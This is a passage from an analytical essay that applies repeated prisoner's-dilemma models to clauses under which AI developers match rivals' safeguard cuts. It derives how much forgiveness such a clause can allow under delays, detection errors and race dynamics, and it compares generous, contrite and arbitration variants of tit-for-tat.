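A clause-holder can use the limit to identify which rules a rival cannot exploit, but not to determine whether such a rule would succeed among many others. In 1992 Sigmund, a mathematician in Vienna, and his former student Nowak tested this with a simulated population.

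They drew 99 reactive rules at random. Each rule consisted of two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the other side cooperated and the probability of cooperating after it defected. They added one more rule by hand, a slightly unreliable tit-for-tat with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. All 100 rules began with equal shares of the population and played infinitely long games against one another for Axelrod's points. Rules that scored above average gained share, and the rest lost it.

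The rules closest to constant defection grew first, by exploiting those that cooperated too readily, and the reciprocators seemed to have disappeared. Once the easy victims were gone, the defectors did poorly, while the few remaining players of near-tit-for-tat did well with one another and began to take over. With the defectors gone, a more forgiving rule lost less to errors and was no longer at risk of being exploited, so it overtook near-tit-for-tat. The population ended up with the rule closest to one that always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives one defection in three. Nowak and Sigmund called tit-for-tat "the pivot, rather than the aim" of this process, in a passage that Grim quotes in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996). When Nowak and Sigmund left out the near-tit-for-tat rule, most runs ended close to constant defection.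 Sigmund told *Discover* that he did not want to give the impression that generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

Grim repeated the experiment with 121 evenly spaced rules and got the same sequence in clearer steps. Near-tit-for-tat had effectively eliminated the defectors by the 250th generation. Rules that forgave 10, 20 and finally 30 percent of defections then took over in turn, and the process stopped there. The generous rules won only because of noise. Grim points out that a tit-for-tat player that never made errors would have blocked them, because no generous rule could outscore it.

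Núñez Rodríguez and Neves later proved this result for a smaller population containing only constant defectors, near-tit-for-tat players and players following one generous rule. From some starting mixtures, the generous players take over completely if their forgiveness rate is below the limit. If the rate is somewhat above the limit and the payoffs are like Axelrod's, they can still outlast the defectors, but near-tit-for-tat players also survive. Crossing the limit therefore has a less abrupt effect in a population than between two players.

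However, Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014), in *Reactive Strategies*, found that the winner depends on how many rules are in the pool. They spread the rules over a grid and made it progressively finer. Generous tit-for-tat won on coarse grids, but defection won once each side of the grid had more than 13 steps, or more than 6 in one version of the equations. On a fine grid, neighboring rules hardly differ, and a rule that reciprocates slightly more than its neighbor has trouble getting established among defectors. Grim's grid had ten steps to a side, which was coarse enough for generosity to win.

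The figure of one third also depends on how the players interact. When Grim placed them on a two-dimensional grid, where each played only its neighbors and copied whichever of them scored best, the most successful rule forgave two defections in three. The case for some forgiveness has broader support. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, considered every possible rule rather than only reactive ones. They proved that when players are patient and errors are rare, no unforgiving rule can reliably withstand all mixtures of competitors.

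### The drift to unconditional keeping

Nowak and Sigmund's process stopped at a forgiveness rate of one third because only the proportions of the starting rules could change. If new rules keep arriving, unconditional cooperators can slowly spread by chance through a population of generous players. As long as everybody cooperates, players that would punish a defection behave and score the same as players that never would. Once there are enough unconditional cooperators, defectors can exploit them, and cooperation collapses.

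Baek and colleagues found this cycle in a simulated population of 100 players limited to the four reactive rules that involve no chance, with a 1 percent error rate. The population moved from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to constant defection, which was the most common state overall. When players could also forgive at random, cooperation did better as long as cooperating lowered a player's own payoff only slightly, because generous tit-for-tat became available.

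In the simpler game, we can calculate how many unconditional keepers it takes for constant cutting to do better than keeping. Suppose a share y of players always keep and the others forgive at rate g. A player that always cuts gets b from a share y + (1 − y)g of its encounters, which is the population's average forgiveness rate. Constant cutting does better once that average exceeds 1 − c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and g at one third, the critical share of unconditional keepers is one half. If the others already forgive at the limit of two thirds, a single unconditional keeper is enough.

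Slips turn the drift into slight selection in favor of unconditional keepers, which never reply to a slip and so start fewer echoes. With the same payoffs and 1 percent slips, a lone unconditional keeper among generous players earns about 0.9 percent more than they do. The advantage reverses when unconditional keepers become common, because a generous player saves c whenever it replies to a slip and the other side lets the reply pass. The two types balance when about 73 percent of players keep unconditionally, well above the share at which constant cutting becomes advantageous.

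In other models, generous players can coexist stably with a minority of unconditional cooperators. Júnior and colleagues modelled four familiar rules under substantial noise, and about 82 percent of starting mixtures settled at 87 percent generous tit-for-tat and 13 percent unconditional cooperators. Defectors took over in the rest. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a similar mixture for a game in which players take turns. Its leading rule, which punishes a defection once and then tries cooperation again, held about 83 percent of the population, and rules that soon settle into unconditional cooperation held about 13 percent. A few players that exploited the unconditional cooperators kept them from becoming more common. So unconditional cooperators do enter generous populations, but whether this leads to collapse depends on the payoffs, the noise and the other rules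 present.

### Whether the drift threatens a few companies

Much of this model has no counterpart among AI developers. Its equations describe shares of a very large population, while the Future of Life Institute's safety index covers nine developers. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, states that such a description is adequate only when the number of players is very large and they mix freely, and that other cases need a model of the individual players. In Grim's replication, the rule that forgave 30 percent of defections fell below one trillionth of the population before it recovered and won. A real population would have needed around a hundred trillion members for even one player using that rule to survive.

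Companies also choose their policies with some foresight. In the simulations, unconditional cooperators spread because nothing preserves a willingness to punish that goes unused. A company can keep a clause because it expects not to use it, much as it keeps an insurance policy. The 0.9 percent advantage of unconditional keeping is also too small for a company to notice, given how little anyone knows about b and c.

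The record also doesn't show developers drifting this way. When companies made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do, they moved from unconditional commitments towards matching, which is the opposite of the shift that the evolutionary models give reason to fear.

Deliberate choice makes things worse in one respect, though, because it lets defection return after it has died out. In the equations Nowak and Sigmund used, a rule that has died out cannot return, so defectors can exploit a population that has become too lenient only if some have survived or new ones arrive. A company can adopt a policy that nobody else currently has, so if cutting safeguards became profitable, some developer could start at its next release.

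For this reason, the limit on average forgiveness seems to carry over even though the drift probably does not. Suppose a developer has three competitors whose safeguards matter to it equally, with b = 3 and c = 1 in total. If two of them forgive a third of cuts and the other never responds to cuts, the average forgiveness rate is 56 percent, and the developer still does not gain by cutting. If the first two forgive half, the average reaches the limit of 67 percent. A company with a matching clause can therefore forgive less when other companies have no such clause, or have one that nobody expects them to use.

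Rivals respond to the rate of forgiveness they expect, which may differ from the rate a company intends. A developer that aims to forgive a third of cuts has a one in nine chance of forgiving both of the first two it sees. To a rival, it would then look like a developer that never responds, and at one major release per round, correcting that impression could take years. The simulated games were infinitely long, so every rule had time to become apparent. A company that forgives at random has to publish the rate, or at least explain each cut it lets pass, if it wants rivals to know that it is forgiving cuts rather than ignoring them.

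## How much forgiveness a clause can contain before cutting pays

AI developers meet none of the conditions required for the baseline limit of 1 − c/b. Missed cuts, false alarms, slow replies and impatient rivals each lower that limit. The formula below is a new calculation from the standard model.

### Deriving the limit

Suppose the clause-holder follows generous tit-for-tat but takes L rounds to respond. L is 1 if it responds at the next release, and 3 if it needs three releases to notice a cut, confirm it and change its own safeguards. The rival must decide whether to keep or cut its safeguards at one release.

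1. Cutting saves the rival c immediately.
2. If the rival cuts, the clause-holder notices with probability d and answers what it notices with probability 1 − g. The chance of a reply is d(1 − g).
3. If the rival keeps, the clause-holder raises a false alarm with probability f and may answer that. The chance of a reply is f(1 − g).
4. So cutting raises the chance of a reply by (d − f)(1 − g).
5. A reply costs the rival b, but only L rounds later, so the rival weighs it at δᴸb.

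Cutting does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

δᴸ × b × (d − f) × (1 − g) ≥ c, or equivalently g ≤ 1 − c/(b × δᴸ × (d − f)).

With perfect detection, no false alarms and δ = 1, this reduces to the baseline limit. With the simpler payoffs, the rival faces the same choice at every release, so a series of cuts benefits it only if a single cut does.

The table uses δ = 0.9, a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. "None" means the limit is below zero, so even tit-for-tat, which forgives nothing, fails to deter.

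| b/c | Baseline limit | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.01 | none | none |

These fairly mild imperfections halve the limit when b/c = 2 and nearly eliminate it when b/c = 1.5. Delay lowers the limit most, proportionally, where it is already low. Waiting three releases instead of one lowers it by less than a quarter when b/c = 3 and by about two thirds when b/c = 2.

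An experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reported in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, provides a rough check on the formula. People played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, and a computer reversed one move in eight. An intended cut therefore appeared as a cut 7/8 of the time, and an intended keep appeared as a cut 1/8 of the time, so d − f was 3/4. (The reversals also weakened the gain from cutting and the force of a reply, but by the same factor, so these effects cancel.) With b/c = 1.5, the formula gives a limit of −0.02, so tit-for-tat just fails. The paper finds that constant defection is the only equilibrium in that case. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, the formula gives limits of 0.24, 0.39 and 0.62, and the paper finds cooperative equilibria at all three. The players cooperated 32 percent of the time at the lowest ratio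 and 49 to 61 percent at the others.

A related theorem about equalizers, the class of rules that generous tit-for-tat joins exactly at its limit of forgiveness, supports the same conclusion. In *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021) proved that equalizers exist only if the continuation factor stays high as errors become more common. A clause can cope with poor information or impatient rivals, but it has trouble with both at once.

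### Missed cuts use up the allowance

To a rival deciding whether to cut its safeguards, a cut that the clause-holder misses is worth as much as one that the clause-holder notices and forgives, because both go unanswered.

With b/c = 2, δ = 0.9, L = 1 and no false alarms, the rival is deterred as long as no more than 44 percent of its cuts go unanswered, whether missed or forgiven. A clause-holder that notices every cut can therefore forgive 44 percent of them. One that notices 80 percent misses the other 20 percent, so it can forgive only 31 percent of the cuts it sees. At a detection rate of 60 percent it can forgive 7 percent of the cuts it sees, and below 56 percent it can't forgive any.

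False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a rival that keeps its safeguards sometimes faces a reply anyway and so has less to lose by cutting them. Only the difference d − f enters the formula, so one more percentage point of false alarms lowers the limit as much as one point less of detection.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Limit at b/c = 2 | Limit at b/c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.38 | 0.59 |
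| 80% | 5% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 20% | none | 0.26 |
| 50% | 5% | none | 0.18 |

False alarms are worse than missed cuts in another respect, because they start echoes. If both developers follow generous tit-for-tat and misreadings are the only errors, then over the long run each keeps its safeguards in this share of rounds:

(1 − d(1 − g)) / (1 − d(1 − g) + f(1 − g)).

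With b/c = 2, 80 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, the limit on the probability of forgiving is 0.26. Forgiving at that limit raises the share of periods in which a developer keeps its safeguards to 92 percent, from 80 percent under tit-for-tat. With 20 percent false alarms, the limit falls to 0.07 and the share is only 58 percent. More false alarms therefore increase the need for forgiveness while reducing how much a clause can contain.

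The earlier finding that better detection makes mutual keeping rarer holds only if the forgiveness rate stays fixed. Under tit-for-tat, raising detection from 80 to 95 percent lowers the share of kept rounds from 80 to 50 percent. But better detection also raises the limit on forgiveness from 0.26 to 0.38, and developers that forgive at the new limit keep their safeguards 93 percent of the time. A company that gets better at spotting cuts should also become more forgiving.

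### One set of safeguards, several rivals

The formula is for two developers, but a leading AI company has several competitors and only one set of safeguards. It cannot cut safeguards in response to one competitor and keep them for the others. If it is already cutting because of a false alarm about one competitor, a cut by another brings no further punishment.

Suppose there are nine comparable developers, as many as the Future of Life Institute grades, and the clause-holder plays tit-for-tat with all of them, cutting if any of the other eight appears to have cut. A rival considering a cut must then allow for the chance that the clause-holder is already cutting because of the other seven. If each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance that none of the seven sets off a false alarm is 0.95⁷, or 70 percent. The rival's own cut therefore raises the probability that the clause-holder cuts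 by only 0.52, instead of 0.75. At b/c = 2, tit-for-tat no longer deters the rival, and at b/c = 3 the limit falls from 0.51 to 0.39.

*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar effect in a model where players sometimes react to the wrong partner's last move. One constant defector was placed among 15 players who forgave a third of defections, with b = 3 and c = 1. When everyone played everyone, the forgiving players outscored the defector only if these mix-ups affected no more than 41 percent of decisions. The more common the mix-ups, the less the players could forgive without letting the defector get ahead.

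A clause-holder could wait until several competitors had cut their safeguards before replying. That would filter out many false alarms, but any one competitor's cut usually wouldn't determine whether the clause-holder replied, so each competitor would have less reason to hold back.

### Whether the rival loses anything

All of this assumes that b is positive and larger than c. If a rival loses nothing when the clause-holder cuts its safeguards, the threat fails at every forgiveness rate, including zero. Published models of AI races differ on whether the rival loses, depending on who suffers from an accident.

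One family of models starts with *To regulate or not* (2019). Developers in this race either follow safety precautions, which subtract from their payoff, or skip them and move faster, at a risk that falls only on themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), they also divide a fixed market benefit each round in proportion to their speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned this kind of race into an online experiment with 338 participants. In each round, a player earned 2.4 points for being unsafe against a safe opponent, 2 if both were unsafe, 1 if both were safe, and 0.6 for being safe against an unsafe opponent.

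With these payoffs, a cut gains the rival 1.4 points (c) and a reply that is certain to come takes away only 0.4 (b), so no matching rule can deter the cut through the round payoffs. Both developers do better when both cut than when neither does, which game theorists call *Deadlock*. The market is worth 4 points a round, and two developers moving at the same speed get 2 each whether that speed is fast or slow, but moving slowly takes a point from each. When the developers are competing only over a fixed market, a threat to cut therefore comes close to encouraging the rival to cut.

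The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives the opposite answer. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Less safety improves its chance of winning, but a disaster leaves every team with nothing. If S is the expected chance of avoiding disaster and e is how much worse it is to see the other team win than to win oneself, each of two equal teams expects

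½S + ½(1 − e)S = S(1 − e/2).

If both teams cut safety so that S falls by a fifth, both expected payoffs fall by a fifth. In this model, both teams always do better when both keep their safety level than when both cut it, so a threat to cut would have some force. But the teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other, so the model shows how much a reply could reduce a rival's payoff, but not that the reply would work.

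Most of b therefore has to come from the danger of a shared disaster. Competitive relief can add to b but is not enough to support a clause by itself. This makes matching an awkward way to protect safeguards, because the clause-holder threatens its rival with a disaster that would also harm the clause-holder. The threat is credible only for safeguards whose c is positive for the clause-holder.

Even a large shared danger may not give the clause-holder much leverage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in a race to be first, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, leaving the fear of being beaten. A rival that expects someone else to run the risk anyway loses little if one more developer cuts its safeguards.

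The same problem arises with only two developers if the danger depends on whichever has the weaker safeguards. Suppose that cutting saves a developer 1 point, that cutting alone also takes 1 point of business from the other, and that added risk lowers each developer's payoff by 1.2 points whether one or both cut. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 0.8, R = 0, P = −0.2 and S = −2.2. With perfect information and δ = 1, the limit on forgiveness for deterring an occasional cut is 0.64, because the rival has gone back to keeping its safeguards by the time the reply comes, so the reply creates the full danger again. The limit for deterring permanent cutting is only 0.20, because the danger is already there when the rival cuts at every release, so the clause-holder's reply only takes back the business it lost. The simpler formula, which uses one b for all situations, would therefore allow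 too much forgiveness here.

### When one cut decides the race

The model so far assumes that an advantage gained at one release doesn't carry over to the next. In a race, it may last, and a single release may decide the outcome.

A shorter horizon lowers δ. If each release has a one in four chance of being the last that matters, δ is at most 0.75, and with b/c = 2 and the detection rates in the first table, the limit on forgiveness drops from 0.26 to 0.11. At a one in three chance, it reaches zero. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies games with a known deadline, in which players can revise their moves at random moments and only the final moves count. The best cooperative plans it identifies under limited retaliation start with full cooperation and gradually reduce it as the deadline approaches. A safeguard clause's forgiveness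 rate that is safe now may therefore become too high as developers start to believe that a decisive model is near.

A lasting lead has a stronger effect. Suppose a cut gives the rival, besides the immediate saving of c, a lead worth 0.1c in every later round, and the clause-holder's reply does not remove it. With δ = 0.9, that lead is worth 0.9c today, so the rival gains 1.9c in total from one cut. At b/c = 3, the limit on forgiveness falls from 0.51 to 0.06.

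In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, finishing in the lead mattered most. The player who had progressed furthest by the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, while players earned only a point or two per round. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

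In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players in the 90 percent group, where caution was most worthwhile, would earn 59 points each by always developing safely. A player who made one unsafe choice in the first round would tie and expect 54 points if the opponent answered it once. If the opponent forgave it, the player would win by half a step and expect about 99. The unsafe choice therefore loses 5 points when answered and gains 40 when forgiven, so the opponent could forgive at most 11 percent of such choices before they raised the player's expected score.

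Late cuts are even harder to deter. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. A player who waits until then to make a single unsafe choice has that same chance of winning before the other player can respond, and comes out about 2 points ahead on average, even against tit-for-tat.

The participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The opponent's previous move predicted their choices best, so they did reciprocate, but reciprocity on these terms did not keep unsafe choices rare. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they did not find the difference they had predicted between 60 and 90 percent. If the pattern holds for companies, c is larger for a developer that is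 losing, so a clause that deters the leader may not deter the company chasing it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine what happens when a company can build a lead in secret. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company learns of the other's progress only after a lag, because models exist internally before release. Speeding up during that lag is the counterpart of cutting safeguards. By the time the other company finds out, its rival is already ahead, and racing in response does not undo that lead.

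The results depend on how dangerous it is to outrun safety research:

- At low risk, the companies cannot sustain restraint with any lag, however short.
- At intermediate risk, they can sustain it if the lag is below a certain maximum. What holds them back is the threat that the other will race forever once it detects a deviation.
- At high risk, they can sustain it with any lag.

That maximum lag is very sensitive to the risk. With one set of the paper's values for profits and speeds, and assuming a constant risk of disaster while the companies are ahead of safety research, the longest workable lag is about seven times as long at a hazard rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. This assumes a threat with no forgiveness, so a clause that let some deviations pass would need faster detection. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group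 METR, follow their internal models. In the safeguard formula, this would lower L and probably raise d, and both changes would allow more forgiveness.

### If the rival would rather keep its safeguards

The limit applies to rivals that gain by cutting safeguards, which they do not in an assurance game. There the deterrence limit is 1, and forgiveness strengthens cooperation. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for mutual keeping, 2 for cutting alone, 1 for mutual cutting and 0 for keeping alone. A developer then prefers to keep its safeguards if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Two tit-for-tat players with 80 percent detection and 20 percent false alarms end up keeping half the time, which is exactly that threshold. If both forgave half of the apparent cuts, they would keep 86 percent of the time.

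There is some reason to think leading developers are in this position for the most dangerous risks. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too. These statements don't commit either company to anything, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that the prisoner's dilemma misdescribes the race, because racing raises the risks to the racer and makes its opponents more likely to race. In the similar high-risk case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint lasts however long the lag, because each company does best to hold back as long as the other does, and neither has to threaten anything.

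An assurance game can still end badly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which also reports the two executives' remarks, models companies that can stop development only permanently. When the risk is high enough, each company would like to stop if the other does. But if news of a stop travels slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a company that stopped first would fall behind before its rival could respond. This is the only outcome if each company has too little confidence that the other is rational enough to stop. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

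A forgiving clause does not solve that problem by itself, because rivals can learn from it how the clause-holder will treat a cut, but little about whether the clause-holder will keep its own safeguards when nobody has cut. Still, a rival that knows a single misunderstanding will not set off a reply has less to fear, and so less reason to cut first as a precaution.

The clause-holder may be in different games with different rivals or over different safeguards. When it is unsure which game it is in, it can stay within the prisoner's dilemma limit, but if the game turns out to be an assurance game, it will have answered some apparent cuts that it could have ignored.

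### The missing inputs

The race models show which quantities matter but provide few values for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to supplying them. It divides the incentive to race into parts due to discounting, the danger a company imposes on others, and the contest between companies, and calculates the size of each for a calibrated period of rapid AI progress. These parts correspond loosely to δ, the shared-risk component of b, and the competitive gains in b and c. However, they describe how fast companies develop AI, whereas setting a clause's forgiveness requires the costs and benefits of particular safeguards.

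No one seems to have measured L, c, or the detection and false-alarm rates. L would be the easiest to estimate because release dates and the dates of safety reports are public, although the time a company needs to confirm a cut and change its own safeguards is not. The formula uses the rival's c, which a company knows much less well than its own.

Of all these unknowns, b/c probably matters most. Between ratios of 1.5 and 3, which nobody can currently tell apart, the limit in the first table runs from almost zero to one half. It may therefore be more useful to turn the formula around and ask how large b/c must be for a given amount of forgiveness to be safe. With δ = 0.9, 80 percent detection, 5 percent false alarms and a reply at the next release, the answers are:

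| Share of observed cuts forgiven | Smallest b/c that still deters |
|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 1.48 |
| 10% | 1.65 |
| 25% | 1.98 |
| 33⅓% | 2.22 |
| 50% | 2.96 |

Even without forgiveness, tit-for-tat deters cutting only if a rival values the clause-holder's safeguards at about one and a half times the cost of its own. Forgiving a tenth of observed cuts raises that requirement by only 11 percent, while forgiving half doubles it. If a company doubts that its rivals meet even the lowest requirement, making the clause stricter will not help much. Improving detection, reducing false alarms or responding sooner would help more, because each lowers every figure in the table.

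## Accepting the response to one's own lapse: contrite tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat ends cycles of retaliation by leaving some safeguard cuts unanswered, which also reduces the expected penalty for deliberate cuts. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a developer responds to every cut it sees unless the cut is a response to its own lapse. It accepts that response without retaliating, which ends the cycle. The economist Robert Sugden proposed the rule in 1986.

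### Standing and the three states

The rule depends on each player's *standing*, which is good or bad. Both start in good standing, and after each round it changes as Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, describe. In terms of safeguards:

- A developer that keeps its safeguards is in good standing afterwards, whatever it did before.
- A developer that cuts them falls into bad standing, unless it was in good standing and the other developer was not. In that case the cut counts as a justified answer.

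A developer that follows the rule is always in one of three states, and it cuts in only one of them.

| State | Standing | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| content | both developers have the same standing | keep |
| provoked | own standing good, the other's bad | cut |
| contrite | own standing bad, the other's good | keep |

Suppose both developers follow the rule and the rival slips in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
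|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's state | content | content | contrite | content |
| Rival's move | keep | cut (slip) | keep | keep |
| Clause-holder's state | content | content | provoked | content |
| Clause-holder's move | keep | keep | cut | keep |

Under ordinary tit-for-tat, the rival would copy the clause-holder's cut in round 4, and the echo of alternating cuts would begin. Under contrite tit-for-tat, the rival knows that it slipped and that the cut was a justified response, so it keeps its safeguards. It also regained its good standing by keeping them in round 3, so the episode ends after one retaliatory cut.

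We can work out how well this repairs slips over a long game. Let ε again be the slip rate, and let p be the share of rounds in which one developer is contrite and the other provoked. The pair enters this condition when exactly one of them slips, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε), and stays in it only if the contrite developer slips again. That makes p equal to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), and each developer keeps its safeguards in this share of rounds:

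1/(1 + 2ε).

The result is 98 percent at a slip rate of 1 percent and 91 percent at 5 percent. Generous tit-for-tat gives exactly the same results at any slip rate if it forgives half of all cuts, because each slip then also leads to one answer on average.

A company can get part of the benefit of contrition even if its rival doesn't adopt it. If the company slips against a rival that plays ordinary tit-for-tat, the rival retaliates once, the company doesn't respond, and both go back to keeping their safeguards. If the rival slips, however, it will copy the company's retaliation and start an echo, with the two taking turns retaliating.

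### Why a deliberate cut stays expensive

Forgiving half of all cuts deters a rival only if b is at least twice c, even with perfect information and no discounting. Contrition achieves the same repair without this requirement, because the developer that cut first is the one that waives its reply. The other developer still answers the original cut every time, so the condition for deterrence remains δb ≥ c, as under ordinary tit-for-tat.

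Refusing to accept the clause-holder's response does not help the rival either. If the rival cuts its safeguards again, it remains in bad standing, and the clause-holder can keep cutting its own without losing good standing. The rival can end this only by keeping its safeguards for one round while the clause-holder cuts.

Contrition also removes the drift towards unconditional keeping that can undermine generous players. A contrite player who answers another's slip gets b in that round, instead of the b − c from keeping, and the other player does not retaliate. An unconditional keeper among contrite players therefore gets c less each time the other side slips.

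Boyd argued in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that occasional mistakes make it possible for a rule to be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare newcomer can spread through a population that uses it. Mistakes do this by exposing differences between rules that otherwise behave alike. A modified tit-for-tat is stable in this sense, but so is unconditional defection. Contrition can therefore protect cooperation once it exists, but it doesn't guarantee that cooperation will start.

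### The comparison with Pavlov and Remorse

Boerlijst and colleagues compared contrite tit-for-tat with two other rules that recover from slips. Pavlov, also called win-stay lose-shift, keeps if both players made the same move in the last round and cuts otherwise. Remorse, which they introduced, keeps only if the player is in bad standing or both players kept in the last round. Remorse takes one round longer than contrite tit-for-tat to recover from a slip, because both players cut once before keeping again.

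The first check, for stability, follows every path that a deviating player could take against each rule. When the continuation factor δ is high, contrite tit-for-tat is stable for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Pavlov is stable only if R + δR is greater than T + δP, and Remorse only if it is smaller. With the simpler payoffs and δ close to 1, Pavlov needs b to be more than twice c, and Remorse needs it to be less. A company that doesn't know b/c would not know which of these two to choose, but contrite tit-for-tat is stable in either case.

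They then simulated populations that began with only constant defectors. New rules appeared at random. Each rule consisted of eight probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of moves and standings. Moves failed 0.1 percent of the time. They ran 100 simulations with a high temptation to defect (T = 5.5) and 100 with a low one (T = 3.5), keeping the other payoffs at Axelrod's values.

| Where the population settled | Runs at T = 5.5 | Runs at T = 3.5 |
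|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants | 79 | 71 |
| Remorse or close variants | 21 | 0 |
| Pavlov or close variants | 0 | 20 |
| Weakling or close variants | 0 | 9 |

Weakling cooperates only when it is in bad standing, so its players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

These counts overstate the advantage of contrition. Contrite players and Remorse players earn the same when they meet. Boerlijst and colleagues attribute the difference in the first column to the larger number of variants that do about as well as contrite tit-for-tat, so a random search finds one more easily. Pure contrite tit-for-tat took over in only 11 runs at high temptation and 8 at low temptation.

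Their results are stronger for players who take turns, which is also closer to how AI companies release models. In that game, contrite tit-for-tat and constant defection were the only stable rules, and every simulation ended with contrite tit-for-tat or a mixture of its variants.

### When each side believes itself the victim

All of this assumes that both players agree on who cut a safeguard first, which they will not if the clause-holder misreads a kept safeguard as a cut.

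| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's move | keep | keep (misread as a cut) | keep | cut | keep |
| Rival's view of its own state | content | content | content | provoked | content |
| Clause-holder's move | keep | keep | cut | keep | cut |
| Clause-holder's view of its own state | content | content | provoked | content | provoked |

In round 3 the clause-holder answers a cut that never happened. The rival has done nothing wrong, so it sees the clause-holder's cut as unprovoked and answers it in round 4. The clause-holder thinks the rival regained good standing by keeping its safeguards in round 3, so it sees the rival's cut as unprovoked too. They continue to take turns cutting, as under ordinary tit-for-tat, because neither developer enters the contrite state, the only state that could end the exchange.

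A disagreement about definitions has the same effect. Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, give the First World War as an example. The order of events is not in serious dispute, but the two sides disagreed about which one started the war. The dispute over GPT-4.1's missing safety report was of the same kind.

Herrera and Kydd built a tournament to test which rules cope with such conflicting histories. Nine rules played 200-round games, and each rule's share then grew or shrank with its scores over 1,000 generations. In one setting, 10 percent of intended cooperative moves accidentally became defections, and players mistook 10 percent of cooperative moves for defections. Mutual cooperation was worth 5 points a round and mutual defection 2. Contrite players averaged 2.17 points a round against each other, only slightly more than if they had always defected.

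The most successful rule in that setting, also called Don't Look Back in Anger, scored 3.89 against itself. A player using it defects in response to a lone defection, but returns to cooperation in two situations, regardless of who was at fault. It does so after two rounds of mutual defection, and when it has just defected against a cooperator and then suffered a defection, which it treats as an even exchange. In the misreading example, this would end the echo in round 5.

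Because this rule is lenient, a rival facing it with the simpler payoffs and perfect information can repeatedly cut twice and then keep once, and receive only one answer for every two cuts. The rule therefore deters cutting only if b is at least 2c, like a clause that forgives half of all cuts. This did not matter in the tournament because its payoffs correspond to a b/c of 4. The tournament's generous tit-for-tat forgave only 5 percent of defections, although the formula for the deterrence limit would have allowed about 70 percent. The results are good evidence against contrition when misreadings are common, but weak evidence that the winner beats well-chosen generosity.

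Herrera and Kydd see the same pattern in relations between the United States and China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Chinese leaders blamed the protests on a Western plot, while the American government saw the crackdown as unprovoked and imposed sanctions. Neither side accepted the other's account or apologized, but within a few years they had resumed much of their cooperation. A single case cannot show that a lenient rule led them to resume it, since both countries also had much to gain from trade.

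Boerlijst and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a variant of Pavlov called Prudent Pavlov. Each player tracks only its own standing. After a slip or a misreading, both players defect for two rounds and then cooperate again, so they never have to agree on who was to blame. However, a constant defector can exploit a Prudent Pavlov player in every third round.

### Letting a third party decide

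Arbitration tit-for-tat keeps the contrite rule but lets an arbitrator decide who is in bad standing. A developer that believes its rival has cut safeguards without cause calls the arbitrator. If the arbitrator agrees, the rival falls into bad standing. If the arbitrator finds that the rival kept its safeguards, the complaining developer does instead. Both then act on the verdict, whatever they privately believe, and that ends the episode even if the verdict is wrong.

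The arbitrator has to be right often enough for developers to use it. Suppose that errors are rare, δ is close to 1, and the arbitrator is right with probability a. A developer that sees an apparent cut can let it pass or complain. If it wins, it may cut once while the rival keeps, which gains it c. If it loses, it has to accept a cut from the rival, which costs it b. Complaining about a real cut is worthwhile if

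ac ≥ (1 − a)b, or equivalently a ≥ b/(b + c).

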